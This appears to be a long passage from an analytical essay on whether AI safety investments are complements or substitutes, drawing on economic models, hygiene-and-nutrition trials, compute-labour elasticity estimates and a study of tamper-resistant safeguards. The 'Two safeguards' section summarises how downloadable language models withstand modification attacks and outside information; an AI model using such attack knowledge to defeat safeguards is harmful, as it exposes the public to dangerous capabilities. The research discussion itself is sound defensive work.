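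The follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), is also about timing and extends the model to estimate the value of better forecasts. A funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines and learns that they are short gains 40% by switching to the right schedule. The gain is 20% for a funder who was nearly certain of short timelines and learns that they are medium.

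One reader of Cook and Corlouer on the EA Forum thought a 2% discount rate was much too high. The reader also objected to a second model in the post, in which the funder builds up general capacity and later draws it down. The heaviest drawdown in that model starts only after the most likely date for AGI, and the reader asked whether this was "a reductio against the model". In a later forum comment, Cook called the 2022 treatment of spending now or later crude.

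I would therefore keep the model's structure, which shows how ρ, decay and prices combine and that a funder's view of ρ can shift nearly the whole budget. I would discard most of its numbers, because the even split follows from one person's guesses.

### Safety research and slower development

Safety research needs computing power, or compute, as well as money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) studies how an AI developer should divide its compute. In the baseline, 50% goes to capability research (which makes AI systems more powerful), 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. A regulator can change these shares but must limit what customers lose.

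The model covers a period of rapid progress, which lasts 18 months if nobody intervenes. The hazard is the chance per month of losing control of AI, given that it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−K).

Here h is the danger of spending a month at the current capability level, and k is the danger of each further step up. In the baseline, more of the total danger comes at higher capability levels. K is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves every later hazard. Slower capability research gives K more time to grow before the dangerous levels arrive, but it also adds months of exposure at each level.

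With the baseline shares, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan then considers plans in which customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. The best such plan cuts the probability to 51%. It starts with over a third of the compute in safety research and tapers to the original 5% about halfway to the final level of capability. In a second version, where the baseline probability is 25%, a similar plan cuts it to 14%. Capability research keeps its 50% share of compute in both cases, so neither reduction comes from slower development.

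These results are for one scenario. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower it to 40%. The fall to 51% therefore depends on the assumption that a pause would help that much. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the period does. In one variant where the danger continues, a plan with constant shares leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

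We can test whether slowing down and safety research are complements by applying the model's equations to one change at a time. The table uses the shares from the best constant plan in a version of the model where customers can't use any extra compute.

| Probability of catastrophe | Capability research at 50% | Capability research at 40.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research at 5% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
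| Safety research at 14.3% | 58.3% | 54.8% |

Slowing down reduces risk by 2.5 percentage points on its own and by 3.5 points once safety research has more compute, so slowing down and adding safety compute are only weak complements.

Safety research and slowing down are slight substitutes in their effect on total hazard, but complements in their effect on the probability of survival. With more safety research under way, each extra month adds more knowledge, so slowing down cuts the total hazard over the period by 9% instead of 7%. But there is also less hazard left to cut, and 9% of the smaller total is slightly less than 7% of the larger one. Slowing down still raises the probability of survival by more when there is more research, because removing a given amount of hazard adds more to that probability when survival is already more likely.

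That last effect is weaker when the risk is lower. If the initial probability is 25%, the same equations give a gain from slowing down of 1.48 points without more safety research and 1.43 points with it, so the two are no longer complements. Funders who disagree only about the size of the risk could therefore disagree about whether these investments are complements.

If safety research is only a tenth as productive as in the baseline, slower capability research increases the total hazard, because the extra months of exposure add more risk than the research done in them removes. Advocates of a slowdown therefore need some confidence that safety researchers will use the extra time productively.

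Even when slowing capability research helps, it may not be the best way to free compute for safety. At the plan Gan uses for comparison, moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research removes 25% more hazard than moving it from customers. But it also delays better models and the release of capability research's compute at the end of the period, if customers could use that compute. At the 11.5% budget, the best plans that also slow capability research lower the risk by less than one additional point. With a budget six times as large, slowing capability research can lower it by another 9 to 16 points.

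In the running example's terms, Gan's regulator has all the influence it needs, because the developer obeys it and it can see how the developer uses compute. The fall from 75% to 51% is therefore an estimate, within the scenario, of what research could achieve with full influence. A funder without such a regulator can't expect the same fall from research money alone.

### Developers and the firms that use their models

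*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a different pair of investments, those made by an AI developer and by the firms it supplies, are substitutes. In the model, one developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot, and both sides can pay for safety training. The firms bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad legal advice, and the developer benefits from safety because it can then charge the firms more.

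If the developer invests n and a firm invests k, the firm's total level of safety is

k + n^a,

where a is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general training suits the firm's task less well than the firm's own. (Tsoy counts the model's initial safety as part of n.) The risk of an accident falls as this total rises, but each further unit removes less risk than the one before. More spending by the developer therefore lowers the value of the firm's next unit, which makes the two investments substitutes.

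Each firm has a target level of safety at which another unit would cost more than it saves, and it pays only for what the developer hasn't supplied. Suppose the target is 100 and a is one half. If the developer invests 2,500, it supplies 50 units of safety and the firm adds 50. If the developer invests 3,600, it supplies 60 and the firm adds 40, so the total is still 100. The total rises only when the developer invests more than 10,000, at which point the firm invests nothing.

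A funder who paid for the developer's safety training in this market might therefore only change who pays, without raising total safety training, though the total would never fall. This is the worry raised at the start about outside work that helps sell products. Tsoy finds that a subsidy should go to the firms while they are investing, because cheaper training raises their target, and to the developer once they have stopped. Setting a minimum for the final product also works if it is above the level firms would choose anyway, though a very strict minimum may lead them to give up the technology.

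The two investments are substitutes in Tsoy's model because the formula adds them. Tsoy adds them because both consist of training data for the same model, which is reasonable for errors such as rude or unqualified answers. The paper explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Some precautions against those may need work from both sides, such as a monitoring tool that the developer builds but that protects nobody until the firms switch it on. Multiplying the two investments would describe that case better, and the developer's spending would then encourage the firms to spend more.

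## Measuring whether two investments are complements

Cook and Corlouer, Gan and Tsoy all assumed rather than measured how the investments in their models interact. Researchers have measured interactions in other fields, and a few have tried to in AI.

### Factorial experiments

The most direct method is a factorial experiment. Researchers randomly assign people, villages or firms to four groups, which get neither investment, the first alone, the second alone, or both. If each term below is a group's average result, the interaction is

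both − first alone − second alone + neither.

The same calculation gave 6 points for the two projects worth 1 each alone and 8 together. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything except what they receive.

The method needs all four groups (neither investment, each one alone, and both). A trial that compares only "both" with "neither" might find a gain of 8 points, but that gain could arise because the investments are complements, because their separate effects add up, or because one investment produced all of it.

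Interactions are harder to measure than single effects. The formula combines four noisy averages, while the effect of one investment compares only two, so the typical error is 1.4 times as large with groups of the same size. Detecting an interaction as large as a single effect therefore takes twice as many participants per group as detecting the single effect, and detecting an interaction half that size takes eight times as many.

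An experiment also measures the interaction only at the amounts it tests. If the Leontief function is right, a trial that adds a little of each input while one is much scarcer than the other will find no interaction.

### Clean water and better food

Children who live among human waste may develop a chronic inflammation of the gut that stops them absorbing nutrients. If so, clean water, latrines and soap should make food supplements more effective. Two large trials called WASH Benefits tested this.

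*Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea* (Luby, Rahman and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in Bangladesh that enrolled 5,551 pregnant women in 720 clusters of neighbours. The researchers randomly assigned each cluster to one of seven groups. The table gives the share of young children who had diarrhoea in the previous week, and how much taller or shorter the women's children were than the control group's after two years, in standard deviations of length among children of the same age.

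| What the households received | Children with diarrhoea | Growth relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 5.7% | |
| Chlorinated water | 4.9% | −0.06 |
| Better latrines | 3.5% | −0.02 |
| Handwashing stations and soap | 3.5% | −0.07 |
| All three hygiene measures | 3.9% | +0.02 |
| Food supplements and advice | 3.5% | +0.25 |
| All three hygiene measures plus food | 3.5% | +0.13 |

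Used separately, the three hygiene measures cut diarrhoea by 0.8, 2.2 and 2.2 percentage points. With no interaction, all three together would have cut it by 5.2 points, but they cut it by only 1.8, so they were substitutes. The same is true if we compare proportional reductions. If each measure had removed the same proportion of the remaining diarrhoea as it did alone, about 1.8% of children would still have had it, but 3.9% did.

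Hygiene didn't make the food supplements more effective either. Children who received both were 0.12 standard deviations shorter than those who received only the food, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 shorter to 0.01 taller. Poor delivery does not explain this result, because more than three-quarters of households followed each measure they were assigned, at similar rates whether they had one measure or several.

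Deaths show the opposite pattern. In the control group, 4.7% of children died, compared with 3.8% of those who received only food and 2.9% of those who received everything. Hygiene alone made little difference, so by this measure hygiene and food look like complements. But deaths were only a tertiary outcome, and the estimated effect of the full package ranges from 0.1 to 3.6 percentage points, an interval much wider than the 0.9-point gap between the food-only and full-package groups. An evaluator who can choose the outcome after seeing the data can often find an interaction of either sign.

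In Kenya, Null, Stewart and colleagues (2018) ran a companion trial with 8,246 women in 702 clusters. None of the measures reduced diarrhoea. Food supplements raised growth by 0.13 standard deviations alone and by 0.16 with all the hygiene measures, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. This is weaker evidence about the interaction, because by the second year fewer than a quarter of households were still treating their water or keeping up the handwashing measures. A trial can't show much about how two inputs work together if people hardly use one of them. *The implications of three major new trials*, a consensus statement on these two trials and a third called SHINE, reports that hygiene measures had no effect on growth in any of them.

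Luby and colleagues note that one measure for many people might do more good than several measures for fewer people. Suppose each hygiene measure costs the same per household, and the budget covers either handwashing for 3,000 children or all three measures for 1,000. Handwashing would spare 66 children from diarrhoea in a given week, based on the Bangladesh figures, and all three measures would spare 18. Even if the three measures together had prevented every case, they would have spared only 57. A funder who paid for all three because they assumed the measures were complements would have helped fewer children.

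There was a good case that hygiene and food were complements, supported by a biological mechanism and by observational studies linking access to toilets with growth. A funder should also be wary of treating research and influence as strong complements just because the argument sounds right.

### Regressions and practices adopted together

When an experiment is impossible, researchers can collect data on firms that made their own choices and fit an equation such as

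result = a + b₁R + b₂I + b₃RI + error.

The coefficient b₃ estimates the cross-partial. If R and I each equal 1 for firms that made that investment and 0 for firms that didn't, b₃ is the same four-group calculation as before, except that the firms chose their own groups.

*Complementarity and Cost Reduction* (Helper, 1997) compares 171 car-parts plants in the United States and Canada between 1988 and 1992. Plants with employee-involvement programmes cut costs as much as plants without them, but in very different ways. In plants without such programmes, costs fell mainly because production grew. Helper takes this as support for Milgrom and Roberts's idea that some production practices are complements. It also fits their point that more than one coherent way of running a firm can succeed. But the firms chose their own practices, and those that chose employee involvement may have differed in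 other ways.

A third method checks whether two practices tend to appear together, which is easy to do with a survey and requires no data on results. If the practices are complements, a firm with one has more reason to adopt the other. But good management can produce the same pattern. Suppose two practices don't interact and each costs a firm 3. Each is worth 5 in firms with capable managers and 1 in other firms. The capable managers adopt both practices and the others adopt neither, so the two always appear together.

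The opposite error is possible too. Suppose each practice is worth 4 alone and the two are worth 10 together, so they are complements. If half the firms pay 1 for the first practice and 7 for the second, they do best to adopt only the first, for a net gain of 3 instead of the 2 they would get from both. If the costs are reversed for the other half, those firms adopt only the second, so no firm adopts both.

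Athey and Stern (1998) examined this problem in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*. In their model, firms choose their practices knowing things about the costs and returns that the researcher can't observe. They show that this can bias several standard tests, in a direction that depends on whether the practices are complements and on how their unobserved returns are correlated.

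The problem remains even with data on results. The table shows average safety scores for two invented groups of AI developers that can adopt either or both of two safety practices.

| What the researcher can't see | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Apparent interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The practices don't interact, but developers that adopt both gain 7 from each practice while others gain 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
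| The practices have an interaction of 6, but developers that adopt both have more dangerous systems and start 6 points lower | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, a common cause creates the appearance of complementarity, and in the second, it masks real complementarity. Both cases are plausible. A developer with a strong safety culture might get more out of every practice, and one with unusually dangerous systems might adopt every practice because it needs them most.

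Athey and Stern show that, under some conditions, many different tests for complementarity have similar biases, so agreement among them can be misleading. They propose estimating the payoff and the firms' choices together, using outside factors that affect which practices firms adopt but are unrelated to the unobserved returns.

For example, suppose a law requires developers in one country to adopt a certain safety test, for reasons that have nothing to do with how well such tests work there. If those developers then also adopt more of a second practice that the law does not mention, the two practices are probably complements. This is the pattern that Topkis's theorem predicts when the pressure to adopt one practice rises. (A fixed safety budget could prevent it.)

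Reviews of this literature give no general reason to assume complementarity. In *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts – Or Is It?* (2009), Ennen and Richter conclude that complementarities come from skilfully matching different kinds of resources, while the evidence on individual organisational and personnel practices is mixed. The first finding is mildly encouraging for research and influence, which are very different resources. Many case studies report that computers and new forms of work organisation are complements, but *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* stresses how hard it is to find representative evidence that the two explain the surge in productivity early this century. Case studies may overstate complementarity if researchers tend to write about firms where a combination worked.

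### Compute and researchers

The best-known attempt to measure an elasticity of substitution in AI concerns two inputs to AI research, labour and the compute used to run experiments. AI systems may soon do much of the work of human researchers, which would greatly increase the supply of research labour. Whether progress would then accelerate depends partly on how well that labour can replace compute.

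Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity, σ, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on how firms respond to prices. A firm that minimises its costs will choose inputs so that

log(compute ÷ staff) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant.

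The slope of the line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ.

The first version of the model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, firms would use about six times as much compute per employee. The second version gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that firms use compute and employees in fixed proportions.

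The two versions make different assumptions about what researchers need compute for. The first counts raw compute. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and firms responded by using much more of it per employee, so it looks like a good substitute for labour. The second assumes that researchers need experiments near the scale of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. If firms kept running about as many experiments despite the higher price, experiments and labour look like strong complements.

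The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their staff numbers include people who don't do research, and they had to estimate many of the wages.

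Whitfill and Wu report that their robustness checks leave both conclusions qualitatively unchanged. That seems to overstate the robustness of the first version, whose elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, when they calculate the price of compute differently. The second estimate stays near or below zero in most of the checks, but nearly all the checks rely on the assumption that the number of experiments is constant.

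Under either estimate, compute and labour are still complements in the supermodular sense. The dispute is about how much extra labour could achieve without extra compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggests ways to get better data. Ideally, AI companies would randomise how much labour and compute each team gets, though this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers to imagine a factorial experiment and estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice as much of both.

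Asking about larger increases would make such a survey more informative. With equal weights and constant returns, doubling one input raises the payoff by 36% if σ is 0.61 and by 47% if σ is 2.58. Few managers could tell these apart. But ten times as much of one input multiplies the payoff by 2.1 in the first case and by 4.6 in the second.

Newer work still relies on borrowed values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes an elasticity of 0.61 from a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI and varies it from 0 to 0.83. This elasticity describes how well one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli's compute runs AI researchers, not experiments, so the quantity differs from the one that Whitfill and Wu estimated.

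In Tadepalli's simulations, learning this elasticity exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers. But the simulations use only values below 1, which make the inputs complements, so they can't show how much it would matter if the inputs were substitutes. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the most important question is whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

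### Two safeguards in one model

Experiments on AI safeguards are much easier to control than comparisons of companies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to test whether they could keep dangerous biological knowledge out of models that anyone can download and modify. They removed documents on the subject from some models' training data, gave others a safeguard after training that disrupts the model's handling of such material, gave some both safeguards, and left some with neither. They then tested how well each model answered questions on related but harmless biology.

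Filtering the training data gave much more lasting protection than the later safeguard when someone modified the model afterwards. But filtering didn't help when a model received the missing information from outside, whereas the later safeguard did. Models with both safeguards resisted some attacks better than models with either one alone and performed about as well in the other tests. No combination withstood the hardest test.

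O'Brien and colleagues call the two safeguards complementary, meaning that each covers a weakness of the other. In the economic sense, the safeguards are complements against an attacker who picks the easiest method, since either one alone leaves an easy method available. They are substitutes against a single method that either one can defeat.

The test can also make safeguards look like substitutes. Random guessing on four-option questions gets about 25% right. Suppose an unprotected model scores 50% and either safeguard alone lowers this to 30%. Both together can't lower it much below 25%, so their combined gain is at most about 25 points, even though each gains 20 alone. The second safeguard might still add a lot of protection that this test can't detect.

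Adding a second safeguard doesn't always help. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false documents about biology, expecting this to strengthen the effect of filtering. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the documents made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

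The models in this study had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models, and the questions tested knowledge rather than the ability to cause harm. Even so, the design is worth funding because it costs little compared with the influence projects it might inform, and the researchers can repeat it with other pairs of safeguards.

### Why the main interaction is so hard to measure

O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models, so their experiment measures how research on two safeguards interacts when nobody has to be persuaded to apply it. Whitfill and Wu's elasticity concerns how developers produce research, and it also doesn't measure whether anyone applies that research.

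A factorial experiment on research and influence would need many similar developers, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, and they differ greatly. The trial in Bangladesh had 720 clusters, and Luby and colleagues left at least a kilometre between them so that one village's latrines would not affect the next village's results. AI developers learn from each other, and published safety research reaches all of them at once, so none would be left as a control group for research.

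The outcome is even harder to measure. A funder who cares about extinction has no past extinctions to count, and a single catastrophe would end the experiment for everyone. Suppose catastrophe is about as likely as not, and the interaction between research and influence changes that probability by 5 percentage points. To detect this by the usual statistical standards, a factorial experiment would need more than 3,000 separate worlds in each of its four groups.

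Historical data can't easily show whether research and influence are complements. Research may take years to produce something that developers can use, and by then the funder's contacts may have moved on and AI systems may work differently. Research, influence and developers' precautions are also likely to have common causes. For example, an accident that increases both research and influence may also frighten developers into precautions they would have taken without either. A regression on such data would then make research and influence look like complements even if they do not interact.

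### Evidence a funder could collect

A funder can still study the smaller question of whether developers adopt finished safety methods more often when someone promotes them. If 20 methods were ready to use, the funder could pick ten at random, pay people to promote them to developers, and compare how many of the promoted ten and the other ten are in use a year later. The units in this experiment are methods, so it doesn't need many developers.

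To measure the interaction, the funder also has to vary the research. It could pay for more testing and engineering on half the promoted methods and half the others. If a developer adopts 10% of methods with neither kind of help, 20% with either alone, and 60% with both, the interaction is 30 percentage points, which is very large. But with five methods in each group, the standard error of the estimate would be about 36 points. An experiment this small could show whether adoption without promotion is close to zero or already common, but it could not reliably measure the interaction.

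Checking whether developers have adopted a method is itself difficult. O'Brien and colleagues note that several developers say they filter harmful material out of their training data, but that none gives precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. A funder might have to pay for independent checks or include disclosure among the goals of its influence projects.

Laws and policies that affect only some developers could provide more evidence. If a new rule makes those developers adopt many more of the well-tested methods but few of the half-finished ones, influence is worth more where there is more research. The comparison is more convincing if the funder writes down in advance which methods it considers finished.

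Interviews would be cheaper. For each unused method, the funder could ask developers why they don't use it. If they say that it is too slow or that they doubt it works, more research might help. If they have never heard of it, or agree that it works but see no reason to pay for it, the obstacle is a lack of influence. Developers may give whichever answer is less embarrassing, so the funder should also ask former staff.

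The funder could also ask people who know the field the survey questions about doubling inputs, with research and influence in place of compute and labour. Each person should answer separately and in percentage points of risk. Their answers would still be guesses, but if they varied widely, the funder would at least know not to rely on a single value of ρ.

Of these figures, the rate at which developers adopt methods on their own may be the most useful. Suppose a technique would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if developers applied it. If the chance that they apply it is 80% without spending on influence and 90% with it, the research is worth 8 points alone and 9 with influence, so the interaction is only 1 point. If the chances are 10% and 60%, the research is worth 1 point alone and 6 with influence, so the interaction is 5 points. Research does nothing in either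 case until someone applies it, but the funder has much more to gain by also paying for influence in the second case.
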